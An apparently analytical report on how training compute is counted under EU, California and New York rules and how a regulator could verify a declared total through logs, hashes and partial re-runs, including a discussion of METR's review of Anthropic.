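DeepSeek reports that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, of which 2.664 million went to pretraining, 119,000 to lengthening the context window and 5,000 to post-training. Dividing the 3.3 × 10^24 pretraining operations by the pretraining hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. If its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is the same as the H100's, DeepSeek's utilisation was about 35%, close to Meta's.

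Chip time can also include work that the rules exclude. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them during the backward pass. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, found that its pretraining runs took 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, a 39% increase caused mainly by this recalculation. The Commission leaves recalculation out of the total, so a provider that measures its operations on the hardware has to subtract it. Meta avoided the issue for most of its run because it could train on 8,192-token sequences without recalculation.

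The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, considers the operation count more precise and often preferable. But its *Issue Brief* also accepts chip time, especially for a first estimate to identify models that need a closer look. Chip time is easier to use for post-training, where a developer may run hundreds of small jobs with different settings and keep better records of chips than of tokens.

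### Which operations belong in the total

The European Commission uses two totals. To decide whether a model passes the 10^23 threshold for being general-purpose, a provider counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether the model passes 10^25, the provider counts "cumulative" compute, which as a general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission lists examples of what to include and leave out, and notes that the list may change.

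Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), who advised the Commission's Joint Research Centre, had suggested a narrower starting point for the cumulative total, namely all compute that directly updates the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. Epoch AI counts pretraining and post-training compute but not supporting work such as generating synthetic data, according to its *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Its public estimates may therefore be lower than a correct EU declaration for the same model.

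The table compares the EU guidelines with the California and New York definitions and the Forum's advice.

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | California and New York | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | counted | counted | not addressed |
| Private synthetic data | counted | not mentioned | not addressed |
| Public synthetic data | left out | not mentioned | not addressed |
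| Exploratory and discarded runs | left out | not mentioned | left out |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | left out | not mentioned | not addressed |
| Models whose weights are merged | counted | not mentioned | counted if the result is then trained further |
| Recalculation to save memory | left out | not mentioned | left out |
| Operations in different number formats | counted equally | no distinction | counted equally |

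#### Reinforcement learning

DeepSeek spent 0.2% of its chip time for DeepSeek-V3 on post-training. For R1-Zero, a later DeepSeek model trained to reason step by step, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. If a developer pretrains a model with 8.5 × 10^24 operations, adding 0.2% barely changes the total, but adding a fifth raises it to 1.02 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. Epoch AI also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Outsiders can seldom tell how much compute a company used for reasoning training. When Erben and colleagues wrote, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared details.

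Reinforcement learning also has no single multiplier like the 6 in pretraining. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training then favours the answers that scored better than the rest of the group. Compute goes into writing the answers, running them through an unchanged copy of the model that keeps the new version from drifting too far, and updating the model. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts 8 operations per parameter per token: 2 for writing, 2 for the unchanged copy and 4 for the backward pass. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the full 6 for the update, because it includes a fresh forward pass, for a total of 10. Both counts are defensible, and the second is a quarter higher than the first.

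PPO, an older method, trains a second model (the critic) that predicts how good each answer will be. *Neural Thickets* counts 14 operations for PPO. The Commission excludes compute used to train such helper models, which brings the count back to 8.

The Commission's exclusion covers the compute used to train a helper model, but its guidelines don't mention the compute used to run one. Chen and colleagues used other language models to score their model's answers throughout training, sometimes with several calls for each answer. Under the Commission's general rule, this compute should count because the scores shaped what the model learned, but a provider could argue that the exclusion for reward models covers it. The state definitions mention reinforcement learning but don't describe what it includes.

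#### Synthetic data

Generating text takes only forward passes, so it uses 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training on the same text. But developers often generate much more text than they keep. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives a figure of 2 × R operations per parameter per token kept when a developer needs R attempts to get one usable answer.

When Meta post-trained Llama 3, it typically had the model write between 10 and 30 answers to each question and selected the best for training. Writing them takes between 20 and 60 operations per parameter for each token of the chosen answer, and one training pass over that answer takes 6. Generating the answers therefore takes three to ten times as much compute as one training pass, though the ratio falls if the developer trains on the same answer several times.

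The European Commission counts the compute used to generate these discarded answers. For example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The state definitions don't mention synthetic data and may treat similar work differently. Generating answers for reinforcement learning is naturally part of a stage that the laws name, but generating them so the developer can fine-tune the model on the best ones looks more like preparing a dataset, which the laws leave out.

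Generating synthetic data for pretraining can also take significant compute. Microsoft used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to write synthetic text for its small model phi-4. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text came to about a quarter of the pretraining compute, though it calls this an extreme case.

The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a provider may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. The exception makes sense for data that someone else put on the web, but the guidelines don't limit it to such data, so a provider could apparently leave out the compute used to generate its own dataset by publishing it. Few companies would give rivals a valuable dataset just to stay below a threshold, but a company that already releases its data openly would lose nothing by using the exception.

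#### Failed and discarded runs

Developers run many experiments before the main run, and some large runs fail. The European Commission leaves out compute that helped the model only "through lessons learnt by humans". The excluded compute includes exploratory research on better training methods and failed synthetic data experiments whose results the provider discards. The Frontier Model Forum also leaves out discarded versions and branches, since none of their information goes into the final model. DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours likewise leaves out earlier research and trial runs.

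Neither body mentions steps that a developer repeats after a crash or a rollback. The repeated work doesn't add to the final model, so the reasoning for discarded branches should apply to it. An operation count based on the tokens in the final run leaves this work out, but a chip-time count includes it unless the utilisation figure allows for it.

Excluding failed runs is right in principle, but the result depends on how the provider describes its work. Suppose a company stops a run at 0.6 × 10^25 operations because the model is disappointing, then trains a new one with 0.7 × 10^25. If the new model starts from random parameters, the company declares nothing for the failed run. If it starts from the old weights, the Commission counts both runs, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25. If the company uses the old model to write training data for the new one, the Commission counts the operations spent writing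 the data but not the 0.6 × 10^25. An official would need to see where the new model's initial weights and data came from to tell these cases apart, because all three use the same chips for the same length of time, apart from the time spent writing the data.

#### Distillation

Epoch AI gives DistilBERT as an early example of distillation, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it imitated with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta distilled the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one.

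When a small model is distilled from a larger one, the European Commission excludes the larger model's training compute from the small model's total. If that compute were included, a model small enough to run on a phone would count as a systemic risk merely because it was distilled from a very large model. Excluding it means that a model can have abilities that came from a run several times the size of its declared total. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk, but the California and New York definitions contain no similar power.

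Epoch AI identifies another use of compute, which is running the larger model to produce the outputs that the smaller one learns to imitate. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a model with a trillion active parameters processes the same tokens to produce those outputs. Training the smaller model takes 0.9 × 10^25 operations, and the larger model's forward passes take 3 × 10^25. The Commission's exclusion covers only the larger model's training, and its general rule suggests that the forward passes should count, as private synthetic data does. The smaller model's total would then be 3.9 × 10^25. But the guidelines don't make clear whether the passes count, and a provider that left them out would be below the 10^25 threshold and declare nothing to the Commission.

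#### Merged and reused models

Developers can combine several models by averaging their weights, or start a new model from the weights of an old one. In both cases, the European Commission adds the compute used to train the original weights to the new model's total. Meta averaged models at each stage of Llama 3's post-training, using models from experiments with different data and settings. Under the EU rule, the compute for an experiment would count only if its weights went into the average.

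For EU purposes, the compute of a model built by training an older Claude further therefore includes the older model's compute. Anthropic's claim that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP had left that question open, among others. The state laws appear to reach the same result, because they add the compute of later modifications to that of the original run.

State law is less clear on how to count compute for merged models. If a developer trains two separate models with 0.6 × 10^26 operations each and averages them, the EU total is 1.2 × 10^26. California might treat the merger as a "material modification" of one model, but it isn't clear that the other model's compute would then count. The Frontier Model Forum would count the compute of both if the developer then trained the combined model further. It keeps the totals separate when models work side by side, such as a chat model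 and a safety filter.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on how governments could regulate the compute a model uses after training, cites four ways to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold. They are fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and giving a model more compute when it answers. The EU rule on existing weights should cover reusing and enlarging models, at least when one company does all the training. No rule about training compute can cover the last method.

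A developer may also make several products from one base model. Suppose it pretrains a model with 0.7 × 10^25 operations, then spends 0.2 × 10^25 on a chat version and another 0.2 × 10^25 on a coding version. Each version has taken 0.9 × 10^25. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the pretraining run as part of the same model's life, which suggests a total of 1.1 × 10^25. But the general rule is based on capabilities, and the coding work adds nothing to the chat version's capabilities. The guidelines don't resolve this conflict. The Frontier Model Forum assumes separate totals, and proposes that if several variants pass a threshold, developers report only the best one in a given period, such as six months.

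#### Number formats

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whether the chips work with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same because it considers the number of operations the main driver of capability. The state definitions have the same effect, since they don't distinguish between number formats.

The number format does not affect a compute estimate based on an operation count, but it can double one based on chip time. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 largely in an 8-bit format, which its chips process about twice as fast as a 16-bit one. The run's 340 trillion operations a second per chip are about 35% of the 16-bit peak but only 17% of the 8-bit peak. A developer that took the 8-bit peak and assumed 35% utilisation would declare twice the true total. Either peak is acceptable, provided that utilisation is measured against the same one.

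### The 30% margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate within an overall margin of 30% of the reported figure, because exact totals are hard to obtain, particularly before training is complete. Since the margin is a percentage of the reported figure and not of the true total, an estimate can be up to about 43% above the true total but only about 23% below it.

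| Reported estimate | Range of true totals within the margin |
|---|---|
| 0.75 × 10^25 | 0.53 to 0.98 × 10^25 |
| 0.95 × 10^25 | 0.67 to 1.24 × 10^25 |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.77 to 1.43 × 10^25 |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 to 1.95 × 10^25 |

An estimate between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25 could therefore belong to a model on either side of the threshold. A provider that estimates 0.95 × 10^25 in good faith doesn't notify, even though the true total may be 1.2 × 10^25.

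The choice between accepted methods can determine whether a provider has to notify. For a run like Llama's but about a quarter of the size, the simple formula gives 0.9 × 10^25, and including attention at 8,192 tokens raises this to 0.98 × 10^25. If the same provider used its chip-hours with the 50% utilisation from the Commission's examples, it would get about 1.2 × 10^25 and would have to notify. A provider could calculate all three and report the one it preferred. To guard against this, the Commission requires the figure to reflect the provider's best judgement and expects the provider to document its method, assumptions and uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum is stricter about shortcuts in the formula, such as ignoring small components of the model, and accepts them only if together they change the total by less than 5%.

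The margin covers estimation errors, but not leaving out a whole stage that the guidelines include, even if the omission changes the total by less than 30%. For example, a provider whose true total is 1.1 × 10^25 operations might leave out the 0.2 × 10^25 used to generate private synthetic data and report 0.9 × 10^25. The reported figure would be within 30% of the true total, but the provider would know it was incomplete.

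California and New York don't state a margin, and their definitions don't specify a method that a developer could use to defend its count. A developer whose good-faith estimate runs from 0.8 to 1.2 × 10^26 has to decide for itself which end of the range to use.

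## Checking a declared figure against training logs

A regulator can test a declared compute total without a site visit by checking whether the developer's own numbers agree with one another. If they agree but doubt remains, the regulator can trace the total back to the records the run left on the developer's machines. The Commission can probably demand those records under Article 91, but no regulator appears to have published such a check. The hypothetical case below shows how one might work.

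A developer sells a model in the EU and states in its technical file that training took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 10% below the systemic-risk threshold, so the developer has sent no notification. The file describes a dense model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. According to the file, training ran on 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 35% utilisation and used 6,500 megawatt-hours of electricity.

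### Desk checks

| Check | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips and time | 10,000 chips × 30 days × 989 trillion a second × 35% | 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Speed | 15 trillion tokens ÷ 10,000 chips ÷ 30 days | about 580 tokens a second per chip |
| Energy | 6,500 megawatt-hours ÷ 7.2 million chip-hours | 0.9 kilowatts per chip |

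All four results are plausible, and the first two match. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because developers usually calculate utilisation from an operation count, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, so the second result may only repeat the first.

DeepSeek reported that pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. That comes to about 54 days, which fits its statement that the run took less than two months. But it also reported a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that rate by the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly 2.664 million. The total was therefore probably calculated this way rather than read from the cluster's records. It may still be correct, but a checker can't use it to confirm the token count.

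The exact match in the invented case also needs explaining, because pretraining alone accounts for the whole 9.0 × 10^24. The Commission counts compute used for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data as well, so the developer either did almost none of this work or left it out of the declared figure.

The token count is the hardest input to check from outside, because it can't be determined from the weights. The same model would reach the 10^25 threshold if it were trained on 16.7 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The chip figures leave similar uncertainty, because 10,000 H100s running for 30 days would pass the threshold at 39% utilisation, and Meta's chips averaged 41% while Llama was training. A desk check can therefore show that 9.0 × 10^24 is possible, but it can't rule out 1.05 × 10^25.

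Energy use gives a coarser test. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling add to that, so 0.9 kilowatts per chip is reasonable. If the developer had declared 3,000 megawatt-hours, the draw would be 0.42 kilowatts per chip, which is low for a chip supposedly training around the clock. The test works only if the developer metered the energy instead of estimating it from compute.

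The declared run also has to fit the developer's other statements. If it had announced that its cluster opened three weeks before the end of training, it could not have trained there for 30 days. If it had told investors that it owned 4,000 H100s, the regulator would ask it to account for the other 6,000.

An outside estimate helps only when it differs greatly from the declared figure. Epoch AI's test-score method missed by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an estimate of 2 × 10^25 for this model would be compatible with the declaration. An estimate of 10^26 would be incompatible and would justify requesting the logs. Epoch AI's more precise estimates often start from chip counts and training times that the developer itself has published. Then agreement shows only that the developer has told the public and the regulator the same thing.

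### What each record contains

A training run leaves records in several systems, which different teams, and sometimes different companies, maintain.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training program's log | step number, loss, tokens processed, speed, time of each checkpoint | work by any other program |
| Job scheduler | which job held which machines, who started it, start and end times | how hard the machines worked |
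| Chip monitors | share of time busy, power draw, temperature, errors | which model the work was for |
| Power meters | electricity used by a room or a building | which job used it |
| Cloud bill | chip-hours charged to a customer | whether the chips did anything |

To trace a total, a checker should work backwards from the finished model. The training log should show the step at which the program saved the checkpoint behind the released weights. Suppose the log ends at step 1,500,000 and the settings file gives a batch of 10 million tokens. That makes 15 trillion tokens, as declared, and over 30 days it works out to one step every 1.7 seconds. The checker can compare that pace with the times printed beside the steps.

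Next the checker needs to find out whether the run started from random parameters or from a trained model. A model with random parameters gives every token in its vocabulary nearly equal probability, so its first loss is close to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is 11.8. If the first loss in the log is about 2, the run started from a model that was already trained, and under the Commission's rule the compute used to train that model counts toward the total.

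The checker can then look up the job's identifier in the scheduler's records, which should show the same job on the same machines over the same hours. Chip monitors should show those machines busy, and the machines' power draw should rise when the job starts and drop when it crashes. The bill or the power meter should cover at least as many hours as the scheduler's records. The checker must repeat these checks for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and data generation, which usually run as separate jobs. Many of these jobs are small, and a checker who starts from the pretraining log alone will miss them.

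Software could collect much of this while the model trains. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that automatically records each job's datasets, base model, settings, software environment, resource use, results and logs. The base model is the most useful for a compute total, because it shows whether a run began from existing weights. The paper contrasts this platform with tools that assemble a record afterwards from what a developer has uploaded, which can't detect steps the developer never reported.

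The platform is a proof of concept that handles only small classification and regression tasks, and it runs only training programs that its operators have approved. Vandendriessche and colleagues admit that the approval requirement restricts developers, and a laboratory that rewrites its training code every week would not accept it. The record also covers only the training step, so it would omit compute that another model used to write the training data unless somebody extended the design.

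### Interruptions in real logs

Few developers publish their logs. Meta did so in 2022 for OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model trained on 992 A100 chips. Its engineers kept a diary of the run alongside the automatic records. Over about two months, hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines. Meta estimated that the run had restarted automatically another 70 times or more. Sometimes the loss shot up instead of falling, and the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and tried again.

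A rollback of this kind appears in a log as a step counter that jumps backwards. If the program stops at step 50,000 and resumes at 48,000, the log contains 2,000 steps twice. A checker who adds up every line gets a higher total than one who counts only the steps that led to the final checkpoint. The lower total is probably the right one for the EU.

In its closing entry, Meta reported that the run used about 4.3 × 10^23 operations, equivalent to 33 days of uninterrupted work on 1,024 A100s, though the real run took nearly twice as long. The entry also gives the training data as 300 billion tokens, for which the simple formula yields only 3.2 × 10^23. At 8 operations per parameter per token, the result is 4.2 × 10^23, so Meta probably included the forward passes that its software recalculated to save memory. The Commission does not count these. A checker who had only the two totals might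 suspect a missing run, but the gap probably comes from the difference in counting.

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, has gone further with its OLMo models. It publishes the weights, training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and metrics from the runs, so outsiders can follow loss and speed step by step. But it extrapolated the energy figure for the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo, multiplying the measured power draw of one machine by the number of machines. It trained the model once on AMD chips, using an estimated 135 megawatt-hours, and once on NVIDIA chips, using an estimated 104. Energy estimates can therefore differ by 30% for much the same training, so a checker has to know the hardware to convert electricity use into a number of operations.

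Interruptions have taken up a smaller share of total time since OPT. Meta's Llama 3.1 run lost less than a tenth of its time to them. A developer that now attributes a third of its booked time to crashes is reporting a bad run, but the claim is believable if the cluster was new.

### Thirty days declared, forty-five days booked

Suppose the AI Office asks for the scheduler's records and finds that the same 10,000 machines were booked for 45 days. At 35% utilisation, 45 days give 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, well past the EU threshold. The cloud bill matches the scheduler's records, showing 10.8 million chip-hours instead of 7.2 million, or about $19 million instead of $13 million at the rental price used earlier. The bill adds little to those records, because a customer pays for machines whether or not they are working.

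A booking shows who held the machines and for how long, and several honest explanations would fit the extra 15 days.

| Use of the extra 15 days | Counts towards the EU total? | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The declared run, which in fact lasted 45 days | yes | 1.35 × 10^25 |
| Testing, repairs and idle machines | no | 0.90 × 10^25 |
| Steps repeated after crashes | probably not | 0.90 × 10^25 |
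| An abandoned run whose weights the developer deleted | no | 0.90 × 10^25 |
| An abandoned run whose weights became the new run's starting point | yes | 1.35 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning at 35% utilisation | yes | 1.35 × 10^25 |
| Writing private synthetic data at 10% utilisation | yes | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| Another team's model, or answering customers' requests | no, unless the output went into this model | 0.90 × 10^25 |

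The declared total is so close to the threshold that a small part of the booking decides the matter. Three and a half days of counted work at 35% utilisation would take the model past 10^25. Generating text usually runs at a lower utilisation than training, and at 10% it would take about 12 days. The AI Office would need to ask:

- Which jobs ran on these machines on each of the 45 days, and who started them?
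- Which 30 days does the declaration cover, and why those?
- From which checkpoint did the main run start, and what was its first loss?
- How many tokens had the model processed at the first and last checkpoints?
- Over which hours did the developer measure the 35%?
- When and where did the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning take place?
- Did any other job produce data, weights or scores that the final model used?
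- How much power did the machines draw during the 15 days outside the declaration?

Checking the power use is easy and rules out many possibilities. If the machines ran at the declared rate for all 45 days, the meter should show about 9,700 megawatt-hours. If they stood idle for 15 of those days and drew, say, a quarter of the normal power, it should show about 7,300. A reading near the lower figure would support the explanation that engineers were testing and repairing the cluster. A reading near the higher figure would show that the chips were busy but would not identify what they were running.

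If the last checkpoint came after 15 trillion tokens and the first loss was near 11.8, the declared pretraining figure is correct, however long the run took. The crashes would then have lowered average utilisation over the 45 days to about 23% without adding to the count. If the last checkpoint came after 22.5 trillion tokens, the developer declared only two-thirds of its run.

The explanation may well be a mixture. Suppose the developer replies that it spent five days testing the cluster, six recovering from crashes and four on reinforcement learning, which it ran at 35% utilisation and forgot to include in its declared figure. Those four days add 1.2 × 10^24 operations and bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, so the developer should have notified the Commission. The 30% margin would not excuse leaving out the stage. A regulator would probably treat this omission more leniently than the deletion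 of a log.

Missing records are harder to interpret. Software may delete detailed chip readings after a few weeks to save storage, and engineers often rename jobs or move them between clusters. A gap that affects every job on the system in the same week probably has an ordinary technical cause, but one that affects only a single project's jobs deserves a closer look. These checks assume that the developer has not altered the records and that every run appears in them, and both assumptions need separate tests.

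### METR's evaluation inside Anthropic

The nearest real precedent is a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, rather than a check of declared compute. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

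The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models.

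#### The records METR saw

Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data it had shared, but thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces the summary that METR was allowed to publish. Several items would be useful for checking a declared total:

- training compute metrics "in many relevant domains"
- historical data on how efficient the algorithms were in pretraining and reinforcement learning
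- improvements in compute utilisation

METR also saw headcounts, internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models and the amount Anthropic spent on running AI agents. It held about 15 interviews with key staff, but these interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics.

The summary doesn't mention scheduler records, chip monitors, power readings or bills. METR didn't need them for its question, and the published account gives no sign that it traced any compute figure back to a machine. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time on data collection and analysis for the project, and in a few cases the company withheld information it considered too sensitive. The researchers' help was probably essential, since outsiders would struggle to navigate a laboratory's internal data in eleven weeks. But it also means METR worked largely from figures the company had chosen and prepared.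 An official who sends a written request under Article 91 would be in much the same position, except that the company can be fined for a misleading answer.

Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. That limits a study of capabilities, but it would matter much less for a compute check, which depends on records.

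METR also reports that its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. A compute check is simpler, but the 45-day booking shows how each new record could change the most likely explanation there too. A regulator that allowed only one request and one reply would often stop too early.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe material including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

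Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A month before his December remark about the 10^26 line, Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show others how to go faster.

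The argument that disclosure helps competitors is reasonable for algorithms. It is weaker for a total in FLOP, because a competitor can learn very little about how to train a better model from a number with two significant figures. The supporting records are more sensitive, since token counts, utilisation and the order of the training stages would interest a rival. But a regulator can read them in confidence, so the argument mainly supports keeping logs from the public.

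METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic cancelled this work midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. If that is right, METR never finished the part of the evaluation that most resembled an audit of compute. A checker would likewise have to match chip-hours to purposes for the 15 unexplained days.

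#### What the public can check

| Subject | What METR had | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | metrics in many domains | a statement that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration |
| Unreleased models | benchmark scores | codenames, the months in which training finished, and an overall growth rate |
| Algorithmic progress | historical data on efficiency | nothing in detail |
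| Division of compute between capabilities and safety | an unfinished check | nothing |

The statement about training compute is the only published finding on the subject, and METR says it is confident in it. The statement is about the growth rate, so compute could have kept rising as fast as before. Nobody can use it to calculate the total training compute of any Claude model. METR's data may well have been enough to test McCandlish's December remark, but the public version neither supports nor contradicts the remark.

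The report did reveal some runs that outsiders could not have dated. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased systems as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. These aren't the names Anthropic uses internally, and the report gives no sizes. A regulator could still use the dates, for instance to ask the company which of its technical files or risk summaries cover those three models.

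METR's second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came closer to testing a company's public statement against its internal records. METR compared the report that Anthropic had published in August with a private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

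According to KSL, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's published sentence was defensible given its own estimate, but readers would hardly have guessed the figure of 1.97 from it. A developer that says only that its model is "below 10^25" can mislead in the same way when its own estimate is 9.9 × 10^24. Comparing the statement with the internal figure quickly reveals this, and requires far less access than a full reconstruction from logs.

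METR says that, given the stakes, the redactions leave the public relying on its judgment much more than would be ideal. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also acknowledged it could lose access in future for criticising redactions. These disclosures help a reader decide how far to trust METR, but they don't let a second team repeat the analysis.

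thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. That would put the evidence before people who don't depend on the company's goodwill. For the models that Anthropic sells in the EU, the Commission could ask for the compute records without waiting for an invitation.

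## Showing that the logs are genuine

Nearly every record in the 45-day case comes from the developer. A company that wanted to hide a third of a run could edit the training log, the scheduler's records and the chip readings until they matched. A cloud provider's bill or a utility's meter is harder for the company to alter, but neither shows which model the chips were working on.

The log's own numbers aren't enough to show that it is genuine. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested on small models whether three detectors could recognise a partly invented training record from statistics such as the loss and the size of each update. Each detector rated the invented record as more suspicious than the genuine one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A checker therefore needs evidence that the developer locked in during training, or a way to repeat part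 of the training.

### Hashes sent during training

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a developer sends a regulator only the hash, the regulator can't read the file, but it can check later whether the file it receives is the one the developer had when it sent the hash.

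For a training run, the procedure could look like this:

1. Before training starts, the developer hashes its code, settings and dataset and sends the hashes to the regulator.
2. Once a day, it hashes the new checkpoints, the training log and the scheduler's records, and sends those hashes too.
3. The regulator stores each hash with its date.
4. If a question comes up, the regulator asks for the files, hashes them again and compares.

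The developer can send one hash for all of the day's files instead of one per file. To compute it, the developer hashes each file, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer later hand over one checkpoint and prove that it was among the day's files without revealing the others.

With one hash a day, the regulator would store about 1.5 kilobytes for the whole 45 days, and hashing would barely slow the developer's training. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) hashed the complete state of a language model with 1.61 billion parameters after every training step. Hashing took about 6 of the 28 seconds in a typical step, and they expect to remove nearly all of that time by hashing on the GPUs instead of the host machine.

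A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since a certain date, but not that its contents were true on that date. Hashes would still have helped in the 45-day case, because the developer would have had to commit to its account of the extra 15 days as they happened, before it knew what the AI Office would ask and perhaps before it knew how close the total would come to 10^25. Hashes that a developer starts sending only after a request arrives are much weaker evidence.

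### Records that an outsider signs

An independent party can vouch for more than the date. Vandendriessche and colleagues built a training platform that runs and records each job itself, and protects the record against later changes. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes all the inputs and outputs, writes the hashes into the record, and signs the record with its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and anyone with the files can check them against the hashes.

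The record took about 0.4 seconds to produce, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The tests used small models on a single consumer graphics card, so they are weak evidence about a run on thousands of chips, though hashing and signing should remain a tiny part of the work.

The harder question is who operates the platform, because the reliability of a signature depends on the operator's independence and its care with the private key. A laboratory that ran such a platform in its own data centre would be signing its own records. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a cloud version. For a laboratory that rents its chips, a less intrusive arrangement would be for the cloud provider to sign the scheduler's records every day. The provider could confirm which machines the customer held and when, but not what the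 machines calculated.

### Re-running parts of the run

To show what the machines calculated, a developer can keep a training transcript. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed one in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), as a way for a company to prove that it had trained a model whose ownership was in dispute. Their transcript contains the checkpoints, a record of which data led to each one, signatures of those data, and the settings. Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to regulation in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Training the whole model again would cost as much as the original run, so the checker repeats only a few stretches:

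1. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, together with the order of the training examples, and sends the regulator the hashes.
2. Once the hashes have arrived, the regulator picks some of the stretches between checkpoints at random.
3. For each one, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint, the data, the code and the settings.
4. The regulator trains from that checkpoint for the same number of steps and compares its weights with the developer's next checkpoint.

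If the developer skipped part of the training or used extra data in that stretch, the two sets of weights should differ by more than rounding can explain. The hash at the end of each stretch must also match the hash at the start of the next, and the hash of the last checkpoint must match that of the model the developer released.

The regulator can use probability to decide how many stretches to check. If a share *s* of them is false and it draws *k* at random, the chance that it misses every false one is at most (1 − *s*)^*k*. When a tenth of the stretches are false, the regulator misses them all up to 35% of the time with ten draws, and less than 5% of the time with 29. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten draws on models with at most 500,000 parameters. Between 31% and 49% of runs passed when a tenth of the run was false, depending on the type of model, and none passed when half was false.

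#### What this would cost for a large run

The hypothetical run from the previous section had 1.5 million steps. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about every 29 minutes, the run would have 1,500 stretches between checkpoints. Re-running 29 of them would take about 139,000 H100-hours, or 2% of the original run's compute, and cost about $250,000 at the rental price used earlier. A regulator with 1,000 rented H100s would need about six days.

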